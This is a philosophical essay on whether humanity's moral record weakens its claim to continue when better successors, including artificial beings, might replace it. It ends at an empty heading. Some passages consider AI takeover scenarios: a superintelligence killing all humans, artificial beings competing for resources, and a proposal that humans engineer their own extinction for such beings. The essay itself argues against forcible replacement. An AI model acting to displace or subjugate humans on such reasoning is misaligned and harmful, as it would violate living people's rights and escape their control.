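# Whether a morally flawed humanity is entitled to continue when better successors are possible

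## What is being asked, and the cases it covers

The ethical question is whether humanity's moral record weakens the claim of the species as a whole to go on existing. Humans have enslaved and massacred one another, and they raise and kill other animals in enormous numbers. The doubt about humanity's claim grows if morally better beings could take its place. These successors might be biological descendants who have changed so much that they no longer belong to our species, or they might be artificial beings.

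Philosophers gave human extinction little sustained attention until recently. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the study of it existential ethics, which covers both whether extinction would be good or bad and whether bringing it about would be right or wrong. A finer division is needed here, because a remark such as "the world would be better off without us" could be taken as an answer to any of four questions: whether it would be better if humanity ended (value), whether humanity deserves to end (desert), whether it has a right to go on (rights), and whether anyone may bring its end about (permissibility). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

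### Four questions

The value question is which of two outcomes is better, from no one's particular point of view. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines two complete histories of the world that are the same up to now and differ in whether humans die out by some chosen date. Every being that matters morally for its own sake counts, including animals. This comparison doesn't settle whether human history has been worth it so far, and "better" does not mean "good". One reader objected that a survey announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* asked whether a world without humanity would "be good", even though someone could think such a world better than ours without thinking it good. Torres cites the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who holds almost exactly this view. Knutsson thinks an empty world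 is the best possible one, but would not call it good.

Desert concerns what is fitting for someone to receive because of what they have done or what they are like. Stoner's *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* distinguishes desert from value with a story. An explorer named Bea crashes on a distant planet, with no way to leave or call home, and befriends its gentle, intelligent inhabitants. She then discovers that her brain waves are poisoning nearly everything alive there. If she lives, thousands of species will be extinct within a decade, including her friends'. She stops eating and dies. Stoner thinks she chose rightly, but insists that she was an admirable person who did not deserve to die. Conversely, an old torturer who is now harmless may deserve to suffer even if his suffering would do nobody any good.

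People do claim that humanity deserves extinction. Stoner quotes a textbook on space ethics by Brian Patrick Green, who describes (and rejects) the opinion that humanity "actually deserves to go extinct because it is incorrigibly evil". Stoner himself argues that we should prefer our extinction sooner rather than later, but his case rests on the damage humans do, whether or not they are to blame for it.

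A right to exist is a claim that others not end one's existence, which is more than a freedom to go on existing. A woman is free to pick up a coin lying in the street, but nobody wrongs her by picking it up first. Once the coin is in her pocket, she has a claim that others not take it. Having a right to something is also different from deserving it. If an aunt leaves her house to a lazy nephew, he is entitled to it, although the nurse who cared for her may deserve it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "entitlement" for cases like the nephew's, which depend on social or legal institutions. No institution granted humanity its existence, so "entitled" has to refer to a moral right here. A right can also hold even when violating it would do more good overall. A rich man keeps his right to life even if his heirs would spend his money on a hospital.

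The remaining question is whether ending humanity is permissible. David Benatar, the best-known defender of anti-natalism (the view that it is always or almost always wrong to bring new people into existence), believes it would be better if there were no more people, but he does not conclude that anyone may kill them. Torres reports that Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, which people would bring about by having no children. Even if humanity has no right to continue, it does not follow that ending it is permissible, just as it would be wrong to burn a Rembrandt for fun even though a painting has no rights.

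### May's essay on tragedy

The philosopher Todd May's short *New York Times* essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (December 2018) shows why these distinctions matter. May asks only whether it would be a tragedy if the planet no longer contained human beings, and he tentatively suggests that it would be, but that it might also be a good thing. He sets aside whether it would be bad to live through the end of humanity, and also whether humans deserve to die out, which he calls an important question that "would involve different considerations".

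The pairing depends on the theatrical sense of "tragedy". Oedipus and King Lear each do something badly wrong, and the audience sympathises with them as they fall. May sees humanity as a similar figure. Humans wrong other animals through climate change, expansion into intact ecosystems, and above all factory farming. Humanity still deserves sympathy, in his view, because art, science, and a capacity for wonder that few if any other animals share would vanish with us. To weigh these losses against the wrong, May asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to preserve Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. He also doubts that many of us would seriously consider saving the paintings if a bomb in the Louvre forced rescuers to choose between them and several visitors. He reasons that if art is worth so few human lives, it cannot be worth the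 present scale of animal suffering unless the moral gap between humans and other animals is enormous.

May uses the Shakespeare example to compare the value of art with the value of a human life, but it is weak evidence for that comparison. Someone who refuses to kill a person for the sake of *Hamlet* may think the play immensely valuable and still believe that the person has a right not to be killed. The Louvre example suits his purpose better because the rescuers kill nobody.

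May also asks whether those of us now alive should end our lives if human extinction would be a good thing. He has no final answer, but he points out that living people have much to lose by dying, whereas people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. He can therefore tentatively conclude that extinction would be good without calling for anyone's death. (May later wrote a book on the subject, *Should We Go Extinct?*, which he summarises in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*.) His essay compares a world with humans to a world without them, and does not consider one in which somebody else takes over. Judging that case requires knowing what would count as the end of humanity.

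### What would end

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, and the biological definition of it as the species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies. She treats the two as roughly the same, but it helps to separate them when asking about rights. Each of the eight billion people now alive can have a right not to be killed. They will all be dead in about 120 years whatever happens, and whether the species has a further right to outlast them is a separate question.

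She then describes situations in which the species survives but many people would say that humanity has ended. In one, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. If humanity has ended in such cases, the word "humanity" must refer to something besides a biological species, such as the capacities for reason, culture and flourishing.

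But beings without human bodies could have the same capacities. Finneron-Burns imagines that all of us have transferred our minds to computers, or that machines have become conscious, and that these beings go on making art and scientific discoveries with no living human left. Nick Bostrom, who has written on extinction risk since the early 2000s, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and on that definition humanity would have survived. Toby Ord would likewise extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees with both. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by machines is extinction however well the machines do. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that who writes the symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it makes a difference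 to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind.

Her definition suits the question of value but is awkward for questions about rights. In the world of wretched lives nobody flourishes, so by her definition humanity has already ended, even though billions of people are still alive. It plainly does not follow that anyone may kill them. For rights and permissibility, it is safer to speak of living people and of the species, and to name the capacities separately when someone values those.

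Mogensen thinks the choice of definition depends on why one cares about survival. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will look for successors who resemble us in body and mind. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future can accept very strange descendants, provided, in his phrase, that "they become alien for the right reasons".

"Extinction" needs the same care. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), an openly polemical article in the magazine Salon, uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* and "final extinction" for that disappearance when no successors remain. "Normative extinction" covers cases where the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. In a comment at Daily Nous, however, Torres defines "terminal extinction" as requiring that no successors remain. It is easier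 to say plainly whether an extinction leaves successors.

Whether successors follow us affects what there is to regret about human extinction. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Others also count losses that belong to the condition, such as the end of science and music and great projects left unfinished. If capable successors carry on the science and music, much of this further loss shrinks or disappears, but the harm done to people during the process remains the same.

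### Four ways of giving way to successors

How humans give way to their successors therefore matters a great deal, and four cases cover most of the possibilities.

In gradual change, humans turn into their successors over generations, and the successors displace no one. Small genetic changes, whether chosen by parents or produced by evolution alone, might accumulate until the descendants are a different species. No one dies early or has to go childless. The human species still disappears, and whether that is a loss depends on whether the species was worth conserving for its own sake. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of extinction risk would see nothing particularly bad in gradual change. A borderline case is Torres's scenario in which engineered "posthumans" arise within a generation or two, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. If the remaining humans dwindle because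 the posthumans have crowded them out, this is no longer gradual change.

In voluntary replacement, humans choose to have no more human children and leave the world to successors. The living keep their lives but give up parenthood, and the last of them grow old without young people of their own kind. Benatar himself expects that decline to be miserable enough that creating a few more people to ease it might be justified. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that only the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people can make extinction wrong, not the loss of civilisation or of the millions who would never be born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her on the standing of those merely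 possible people. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that extinction would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because even a unanimous decision to die out would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument is harder to apply when successors would replace us, because it depends on whether our forebears worked for human descendants in particular or for whoever would come after them.

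The word "voluntary" also suggests more agreement than extinction requires. Torres notes that the species would die out if fertility stayed below replacement level, even if some people objected. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000 people. Other people's free choices could therefore end human life for a minority who wanted it to continue, even if nobody used force against them.

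Nobody opposes humanity as such in either of these cases. A right to exist is a claim on others, and here there is hardly anyone it would need to restrain. The pressing question about voluntary replacement is nearly the reverse, whether humanity may choose not to continue. Entitlement matters most where someone else wants what humans have, or wants them gone.

Competition for resources is the case in which humans and successors exist together and there is too little to support both fully. Finneron-Burns quotes Derek Shiller, who would have humans engineer their own extinction so that resources could go to artificial beings with better lives. In the competitive case, the successors already exist and need their share. Whichever group lacks priority might lose land and energy, the children it could otherwise have supported or, in a severe shortage, its members' lives. Torres suggests that humans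 might instead survive but lose their independence, like sheep in a pen or household pets. A bare right to exist does not settle these disputes, because it is unclear whether a group that farms all the land while the other starves has ended the other's existence or only declined to save it. To be entitled to continue in this case, humans would need a claim to some share of the resources needed to live, which raises the question of whether beings who behave better have a stronger claim to that share.

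In forcible replacement, successors or some humans end humanity by killing people or sterilizing them against their will. Killing deprives people of the rest of their lives. Imposed sterility kills no one, but it deprives people of the choice whether to have children, and the species of any future beyond them. These harms are the same however humanity is defined. Torres observes that if a superintelligent machine killed every human being, "human extinction" would not have occurred on Bostrom's definition, since an intelligent being from Earth would remain.

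A right to exist is supposed to rule out this treatment, so anyone who wants to justify it by humanity's moral record has to show more than that the successors' world would be better. They have to show that the record removes or overrides the rights of the particular people who stand in the way, including infants, who have not yet done anything.

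## What it means to call a species morally flawed

The claim that humans are morally flawed might mean that every human being is, that human beings typically are, or that the practices and institutions humans share are. One exception is enough to refute the claim about every human being, and a baby who has never chosen anything seems to be one. The claim about typical people can be true despite exceptions, just as "dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three. But it needs evidence about how ordinary people behave, which a list of tyrants doesn't provide. To support the claim about institutions, a critic has to find cruelty or greed in the way nearly all societies feed themselves, trade and fight wars. That claim could be true even if most people were kind to everyone they met.

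Immanuel Kant's doctrine of "radical evil" holds that all human beings naturally tend to put their own interest ahead of morality. *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (Svoboda 2022) explains that the doctrine is milder than its name suggests. People don't always act on this tendency. Refraining from punching strangers is easy, for example, because most of us have nothing to gain by it. When morality does conflict with our interest, Kant thinks we must still regard ourselves as free to do the right thing. A woman could therefore behave perfectly all her life and still have the tendency, because a being without it would never feel tempted. An infant could presumably have it before doing anything, so babies are not a counterexample to the doctrine. But forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing, requires a misdeed, and a tendency is not a misdeed. If radical evil is the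 only flaw that every human being shares, it can't make every human being forfeit a right.

Svoboda defends the claim about typical people. He thinks that humans in general, probably including himself, are morally bad, but he allows for exceptions.

### A species seen from far away

Svoboda begins by imagining that a space probe finds a distant planet, rich in life, where one species is driving many others to extinction and may destroy itself. So far, an observer might regret what is happening without blaming anyone, since the species could be something like rodents that have overrun their world. The probe then reveals that the species is highly intelligent. Its members know what they are doing, understand the causes, and could prevent the worst with sacrifices they could bear. Their history is full of war and domination. Those with the power to act prefer short-term gains for themselves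 and dismiss the few who protest as cranks, while the majority do not much care. Svoboda thinks we would condemn this species and should judge our own in much the same way, because humans are causing a mass extinction and changing the climate while mostly declining to take measures they know would help.

The distance is useful because readers have no loyalty to the aliens and no excuses ready for them. In the story, the disaster is a moral failing because the species understands the danger and could avert it. But the probe sends back no evidence of anything good about the aliens, such as hospitals, friendships, or someone risking her life for a stranger. The judgment on the whole species also depends heavily on the detail that the majority do not care. If a small ruling class had blocked every reform against the wishes of everyone else, we would condemn the rulers and pity the rest.

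It therefore matters whether most humans care, and Svoboda judges this by what people do when caring requires sacrifice. Thousands of children die every day from easily preventable causes, and he doubts that many people would accept a significant tax increase to save them. He has taught animal ethics for years, and reports that students who learn how factory farms work are often somewhat disgusted, but almost all keep buying the products. This is one teacher's experience, but it is some evidence about ordinary people.

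Svoboda calls his view misanthropy, by which he means the judgment that humanity as a whole is morally bad. This judgment differs from dislike, from hatred, which he takes to include wishing people ill, and from contempt, which involves looking down on them as inferiors. A misanthrope can include herself in the judgment, and can still like people and wish them well. Because misanthropy in this sense is a belief, it can be true or false, and evidence can count for or against it. It does not justify harming anyone, since all the usual moral reasons for treating people decently still apply. Svoboda does think that humanity's disappearance would improve the world and that misanthropes should not have children, but both conclusions need further premises.

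In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd (2021) likewise denies that misanthropy must involve hatred or violence. Kant described an "Enemy of Mankind" who wants to hurt people, but a misanthrope may instead withdraw from society, campaign to improve it, or live quietly within it as decently as possible.

### The Asymmetry Thesis

The probe's findings omit humanity's good deeds, which is a serious problem. Humans have committed atrocities, but they have also rescued strangers and nursed the sick, and the same reasoning applied to those deeds would imply that humans are good. Svoboda replies by appealing to what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, a morally bad feature "counts for significantly more" than a morally good one. He does not argue that humanity has done more harm than good, because he thinks nobody can measure the moral badness of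 a murder against the moral goodness of an act of charity.

Svoboda supports the thesis with judgments people already make. If a vandal slashes a painting and leaves 95 percent of it in perfect condition, the painting loses far more than 5 percent of its value, because we judge it as a whole. If a respected researcher turns out to have plagiarised his early papers, his honest later work does not make up for it. Svoboda also imagines a man who has repeatedly abused children and has saved many lives through charity. We would judge him harshly even if the charity did more good than the abuse did harm. Svoboda offers no theory of why bad features count for more. He thinks the fit with common sense is enough support, and that anyone who rejects the thesis needs to give a compelling argument.

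He also describes a woman who commits one murder and saves five lives, where all six lives are equally long and healthy. If each person had forty good years left, she has destroyed 40 years and preserved 200, a net gain of 160 years. Svoboda accepts that the benefit is much larger than the harm, but holds that the murder still counts for more when we judge *her*.

The thesis does not imply that verdict by itself. If a bad deed counts three times as much as a good deed of the same size, the murder weighs 120 against 200, and she still comes out ahead. She comes out behind only if bad deeds count more than five times as much. Svoboda also thinks we would condemn a philanthropist who saved hundreds of lives and committed a few murders. For three hundred lives saved and three murders, bad deeds would have to count more than a hundred times as much. Svoboda would probably refuse to name a figure,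 given his doubts about measurement. But humanity has done enormous amounts of both good and harm, and "significantly more" is too vague to settle which should decide the verdict.

Another explanation for why we condemn the murderer is that saving people does not give anyone permission to kill. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients may not murder the next one, and if she does, her earlier successes do not cancel the wrong. We can believe this without believing that bad features count for more when we judge someone's character overall. On this explanation, humanity's good deeds do not cancel its crimes, but it doesn't follow that humans are bad on the whole.

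Judging a species rather than a person raises a further difficulty. The woman who murdered also saved five people, so the murder is evidence of the rescuer's character. In a species, the murderers and the rescuers are mostly different people. If Anna kills someone and Ben saves five strangers, nobody thinks worse of Ben. If we treat a population as one person and weigh bad acts much more heavily than good ones, we could condemn a billion saints because of a thousand murderers among them.

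Svoboda can partly avoid this, because the Asymmetry Thesis is only one premise of his argument. He also claims that a great many people commit atrocities or help them along, and that many are not serious about being moral. They cheer for cruel policies at political rallies, and they condemn in other countries what they excuse in their own. If he is right, these claims supply most of the case against typical people, and his argument depends less on the thesis. But it is common sense that most people are decent, and Svoboda dismisses that belief as conventional wisdom that few have examined. He can say that he accepts ordinary moral principles and rejects a careless application of them. Still, his evidence for the thesis consists of ordinary verdicts about people, and those who make these verdicts judge their own neighbours much more kindly.

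Svoboda answers several other objections. Some would blame capitalism, religion or racism rather than humanity. He replies that people create and sustain these things, and that atrocities have occurred under very different systems. Others would excuse people who do not know what suffering they support. He thinks much of this ignorance is deliberate, and that people who learn the truth often carry on as before. Political realists might say that states act from power and self-interest and that morality has little influence on history, but Svoboda takes this as more evidence for his view. He points out to relativists that nearly every society condemns murder and theft. Some might also object that misanthropy is dangerous. He replies that this would not make it false, and that he expects hardly anyone to adopt it.

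Even if all these replies succeed, the Asymmetry Thesis is about how to judge agents, so it can't show that the world would be better without humans. In the numerical case, the murderer's life leaves the world 160 years better off, and Svoboda does not deny this.

### Vices in a shared way of life

The philosopher David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) examines human failings instead of weighing the happiness humans cause against the suffering. According to Kidd's review, *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity*, Cooper sorts these failings into five clusters (hatred, greed, vanity, mindlessness and bad faith) and documents where they appear in industrial farming, fur trapping, medical research, hunting and the neglect of pets. We can see that a battery farm is cruel without working out whether cheap eggs bring more pleasure to customers than misery to hens. In *Better for Us if You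 Leave Now*, a Daily Philosophy review of May's later book on extinction, Kidd recommends this method over May's attempt to subtract animal suffering from human happiness.

A list of vices is not enough to show that a species is morally flawed, since any large population contains some vicious members. Kidd describes "confinement strategies", in which a defender of humanity admits the failings but blames them on psychopaths, or on abnormal conditions such as civil war. To block these strategies, a misanthrope has to show that the failings are ubiquitous, appearing almost everywhere in the human world, and entrenched, so deeply built into institutions and ways of life that a little moral effort would not remove them. The vices connected with meat, for example, include not only cruelty, which might be blamed on the few people who work in slaughterhouses, but also the self-deception of a shopper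 who buys cheap chicken while telling herself that it is "ethical meat".

Kidd defines misanthropy as systematic condemnation of "the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". A misanthrope in this sense condemns a collective way of life and can still admire individuals, as Jonathan Swift did when he wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but loved John, Peter and Thomas. Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, also argues that a negative verdict on humanity does not reduce to blaming individual humans.

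Because Kidd includes the words "as it has come to be", he does not need a theory of human nature. If people were once peaceable and contented, as Rousseau thought, until complicated societies corrupted them, the verdict on how humans live now would be the same. But it would be a verdict on something humans acquired and might lose. Anyone who wants to replace the species because of that verdict has to explain why replacing the institutions would not be enough, and why successors who grew up within those institutions would turn out any better.

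Svoboda worries that too much attention to institutions excuses individuals. Some writers trace war and slavery to the invention of agriculture, and he replies that people chose farming and kept it going, though he adds that slaves and serfs had no such choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames agriculture itself, but it shows only that some people were responsible, and he needs more than that to support a claim about typical humans.

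Another strategy is to confine the charge by geography, since industrial farming and heavy carbon emissions are concentrated in the rich societies of the Global North, and subsistence farmers have little part in either. Daily Philosophy reports May's answer that other countries are moving in the same direction, and Kidd adds that the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi was criticising the abuse of animals and nature some two thousand years ago. Svoboda's examples of mass killing range from the conquests of Genghis Khan to Cambodia and Rwanda. These cases are good evidence that no single civilisation is the source of human atrocity, but subsistence farmers still take no part in factory farming, and only some notion of collective guilt could extend that charge to them. May's answer is also a forecast. If poorer societies would build factory farms once they could afford them, that shows what people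 are disposed to do, not what those societies have done.

### Record and character

Comparing humans with possible successors requires distinguishing what a population has done from what it is disposed to do. Suppose two populations of a thousand are equally willing to hurt others for small gains, and each member does so once a year. In the first population, the tools are simple and each act injures one person. In the second, powerful machines let each act injure a thousand. After a year the first population has caused a thousand injuries and the second a million, solely because their tools differ.

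Svoboda notes that humans can now inflict far more death and suffering than their ancestors could. A bloodier century therefore doesn't prove that people have become worse. Likewise, successors who have done less harm might be no better than humans if they have never had factories or weapons. Greater power also brings more opportunities to help, so a fair comparison would have to include how each population uses them.

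Size and age distort the comparison too. A species of eight billion with one murder a year for every 100,000 members has 80,000 murders a year, while a species of one million with ten times that rate has only 100. Newly created beings have no past. Comparing rates instead of totals corrects for size and age, but not for differences in power. The Asymmetry Thesis could also distort the comparison, because a population that never helped or harmed anyone might rank above one that contained both heroes and murderers.

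Philosophers speak of moral luck when our judgment of someone depends on things outside her control. Two men drive home drunk. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, and the other meets nobody. Many people blame the first man more, although both were equally reckless. If only the recklessness matters, we should compare species by their dispositions. If the death matters too, we can say that the population with powerful machines has more to answer for and more damage to repair, but we still can't conclude that it has a worse character.

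A lack of temptation can also produce a clean record. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that most people behave justly only because they need a reputation for it, and he tests this claim with the story of the ring of Gyges, which lets its wearer do wrong undetected. Svoboda has his students write down anonymously what they would do with such a ring. Virtually all of them admit that they would steal or deceive, but none has said they would commit murder or refuse on principle to use the ring. He concedes that this is weak evidence. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks our neighbours seem decent because we meet them in "very narrow, favorable circumstances", and that they would murder us if it became socially acceptable and profitable. This is a bleak guess, but favourable circumstances could make successors seem better than they are just as much. Beings who needed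 no food and never had to compete for anything might harm nobody for a thousand years, and we would learn very little from that about how they would behave if something they needed became scarce.

Cooper's comparison of humans with other animals faces the same difficulty. In *Humankind, Animals and Misanthropy*, Cooper (2021) follows David Hume in holding that we must compare our species with others to judge it morally, and argues that humans do very badly in the comparison. According to Kidd's review of Cooper's earlier book, Cooper thinks animals can be compassionate and loyal but have hardly any vices, partly because their lives lack the temptations and complications of human society. But if a Labrador lacks vanity only because it is incapable of it, its innocence is not evidence of how a creature with human abilities would use them.

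Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. An honest trader may care about honesty or may only want to keep her customers, and we can't tell which until honesty costs her money. To compare the characters of humans and successors, we would need to see how both act when they could benefit from wrongdoing and nobody would find out. Some successors might pass every such test because they never felt tempted. They would be free of what Kant called radical evil, and more trustworthy than humans in a way that did not depend on luck. Others might have equally clean records only because they had never faced such a test.

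The difference would matter a great deal if either group replaced us, because it would probably also take over our land, machines and weapons. If its members had behaved well only because they lacked these things, their record would be a poor guide to what they would do next. Humanity's record is more informative, because humans have had these things and have often misused them. Those failures are a reason to think badly of humans, but they don't give us a reason to think well of beings who have never had the same power.

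### Whether evolution excuses

Humans did not choose the dispositions that evolution gave them, so it may seem unfair to condemn them for putting themselves and their relatives first if natural selection favoured ancestors who did the same. Svoboda discusses a more general argument of this kind from the philosopher Galen Strawson. What a person does depends on what she is like now, which depends on what she was like earlier, and so on back to the moment she came into existence, over which she had no control. So it seems that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Svoboda points out that few moral philosophers accept this conclusion, but his main reply is that his view does not require humans to be responsible for being bad. A genocide would still be horrific, and the people who carried it out would still be hateful or cowardly, even if they could not have turned out otherwise.

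This reply keeps the judgement that humans are bad, but makes it a much weaker argument against humanity's claim to continue. If people are not at fault, they have not forfeited their rights, and it is hard to see how they could deserve punishment. The reply also fits poorly with the story of the probe, where the rodents escaped moral condemnation because they could neither understand the danger nor change their behaviour. Humans can do both, and that ability seems a better basis for blame than control over one's own origins, which nobody has. On that basis, an inherited inclination explains wrongdoing but does not excuse it, so long as the person could have resisted. A very strong inclination might reduce the blame, as hunger does for someone who steals bread.

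The same standard has to apply to successors. If humans are not to blame for their greed because evolution produced it, then successors deserve no credit for generosity that engineers designed into them or that their parents selected, and they can't have earned our place through it. They might still be safer to live with than we are.

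## Whether a species can have a right to exist, and lose it

Saying that humanity has lost its right to exist could mean that it has lost its freedom to exist, and so has a duty to stop existing, or that it has lost its claim to exist, so that others no longer have a duty to leave it alone. One can be lost without the other. Thomas Hobbes thought that a man justly condemned to death does no wrong by resisting the executioner, so the man has lost his claim but kept his freedom. Bea, the explorer whose brain waves were poisoning her hosts' planet, may have been in the opposite position, with a duty to stop eating but still a claim not to be shot by a passing stranger.

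Benatar denies that people are morally free to create children, but his argument does not remove their claim not to be killed. Successors could justify replacing humans by force only if humans had lost that claim.

Claims also differ in how much they require of other people. A claim not to be killed requires only that others not kill you, while a claim to be kept alive requires them to provide food or medicine. A species' claim to be kept going would require some of its members to have children.

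### Who could hold the right

*The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (Feinberg, 1974) defines a right as a claim to something and against someone. Philosophers disagree about what can hold a right. On the interest theory, a right protects an aspect of the holder's well-being that is important enough to put others under a duty. On the choice theory, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. A lender's right, for example, is the choice to demand repayment or forgive the debt. The choice theory has trouble explaining how babies can have rights, since they cannot release anyone from a duty. It also seems to exclude species, because a species does not make decisions.

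Feinberg argues that a species also can't have rights under the interest theory. He begins with individual animals, which some philosophers had said can't have rights because they can't go to court or understand that someone has wronged them. Feinberg replies that babies can't do these things either, and that lawyers act on their behalf. But a representative needs some interest to represent. The Taj Mahal's caretakers protect it for the sake of a nation's pride or visitors' pleasure, not for its own sake. The building has no desires, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Feinberg thinks interests are made out of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. He concludes that only beings who have interests, or can come to have them, can have rights, which includes dogs but excludes redwoods.

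Feinberg then applies the test to species. He writes that a whole collection "cannot have beliefs, expectations, wants, or desires". Individual elephants have interests, but the species does not. In his view, we have a duty to protect threatened species, but we owe it to future human beings, for whom we are looking after the planet. He grants that saving a species may be morally more important than saving a single animal.

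Nations and churches have no feelings either, yet we say that they have rights. Feinberg answers that an institution has a charter or constitution, with rules that give particular people the job of acting for it. When a state has a right to collect taxes, certain officials have the right to demand money from certain citizens, and the state's interests are ultimately those of its members. A biological species is a collection of creatures with important traits in common, and it has no such rules or officials.

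Some writers treat humanity as more than a collection of people. Finneron-Burns notes that Ord describes it as something greater than ourselves, which could presumably stay the same even if different people replaced everyone now alive. She points out that the good of such an entity could conflict with the good of the people in it. If preventing a climate catastrophe required living people to give up so much that they suffered, humanity might last longer while its present members did worse. But we can describe this as a conflict between future people, who will need a climate they can live in, and living people, who would rather keep conveniences such as washing machines, without supposing that humanity itself wants anything.

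### The voluntary end of the species

Feinberg believes that future people have rights against us even though we cannot know who they will be. He compares them to shadowy human forms seen in the distance. We must not throw bombs towards those forms, even if we don't know their names or how many there are. By this reasoning, a bomb set to explode in two hundred years would violate the rights of the people it killed.

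These rights are contingent, however, since they protect the interests people will have if they come to exist. Feinberg finds no right to come into existence. He imagines that the whole world converts to an ascetic religion that forbids sex, or that all humans voluntarily agree to have no more children, and the species dies out within a few decades. Nobody could complain on behalf of the next generation, because there would not be one. He calls this outcome "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but concludes that it would violate no one's rights. He adds that if people could ever agree to this, their agreement would be a symptom of the species' biological unsuitability for survival.

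Another part of his paper weakens this conclusion. Feinberg thinks that some interests survive their owner's death. In his view, if we promise a dying man that we will carry out his will, we owe it to him to do so, and we wrong the recently dead if we spread damaging lies about them. Many people have died wanting their families, or humanity, to continue. If that interest survives too, the converts to the ascetic religion may be wronging their grandparents, as Kaczmarek and Beard's argument about our forebears' sacrifices would suggest. Feinberg could reply that a wish creates no obligation unless someone promised to fulfil it. He also thinks that surviving interests fade with time, so even if the dead had a valid claim, it would not require humanity to continue for ever.

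### Value and duty without a right

In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985), the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston describes a species as a living line that runs through its members, not only a collection of them. Each member inherits a form of life and passes it on. The good of the line can differ from the good of an individual. A wolf harms the elk it kills, but predation can keep elk healthy as a species. He therefore considers destroying a species worse than killing its current members, because extinction ends the process that produces them.

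Feinberg would say that this good is only a metaphor. We say that a rose bush flourishes when a gardener pinches off its dead flowers, but she is working against its tendency to produce seeds, and the interest being served is hers. This is a fair point about garden roses, but it is weaker for wild elk, whose lines lasted for ages before anyone took an interest in them. Rolston's view is at least a plausible account of why a species might be valuable for its own sake. But it does not give the species a right, because something can be valuable for its own sake without having any claim on us.

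Valuing every species line is also an awkward way to defend humanity, because the human line is one among millions and is now ending many of the others. Someone who cared only about how many lines survive might save more of them by ending ours. How successors replaced us would matter too. If humans gradually changed into them, the line would continue under another name, whereas machines would belong to no biological line.

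Other philosophers value humanity in particular. Mogensen mentions those who think we should conserve existing things of value, including humanity. Finneron-Burns discusses one of them, Johann Frick, who holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we can respond to this value by protecting humanity without wanting as many people as possible. She points out that humanity is more like a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace the old ones, than like the Great Sphinx, which can last without anyone making more sphinxes. Humanity can't be conserved unless some people have children, so a reason to conserve it is also a reason for somebody to become a parent.

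The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued that humanity has a duty to continue. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he held that an individual may be free to commit suicide but humanity is not. He based this duty on the human capacity to take responsibility for what we do, which he thought obliges those who have it to keep it in the world. He did not base it on the rights of future people, who cannot demand that we create them. On his view, Feinberg's converts would do something terribly wrong even though they wronged no particular person.

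A wrong with no victim is a coherent idea, and burning a Rembrandt may be another example. But if the point is to keep responsibility in the world, successors who could also take responsibility would seem to do just as well, and morally better successors might exercise it better than we have. Jonas was concerned with *human* life and wary of attempts to redesign it, so he would need some further reason why humans must be the ones who bear responsibility.

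Anyone who makes the survival of the species an overriding duty also has to say what people may do to fulfil it. If births fell too low, a government might want to force women to become pregnant. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas's ethics, ends with a chapter on whether it is permissible to be inhumane so that humans continue to live on Earth.

Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, argues in *On the survival of mankind* (Narveson, 1983) that we have no duty to keep the species going under either contract theories, which base morality on terms that people could agree to, or libertarian theories, which base it on individuals' rights to be left alone. His reason is that people who do not exist can't be parties to a contract or hold rights that restrict what we do now. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness have a reason to create more happy people, but those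 who care only about the people who will actually exist do not. Narveson sees survival as something that people collectively want, and concludes that governments may not compel or prevent births to secure it.

In *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, Narveson treats a claim about rights as a claim that somebody may compel us, whereas other moral claims leave us "in for a session with our consciences". He also notes that it would be strange to bargain with people whose existence depends on the bargain. We can't threaten not to create them if they refuse our terms, because until we create them there is nobody to threaten. This explains why no contract could oblige us to have descendants. But he also concludes that we have no literal duties to the people who will in fact follow us, which is much harder to accept. Someone who plants a bomb with a two-hundred-year fuse seems to wrong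 the people it kills, even though they never made an agreement with the planter.

### Genocide and the rights of groups

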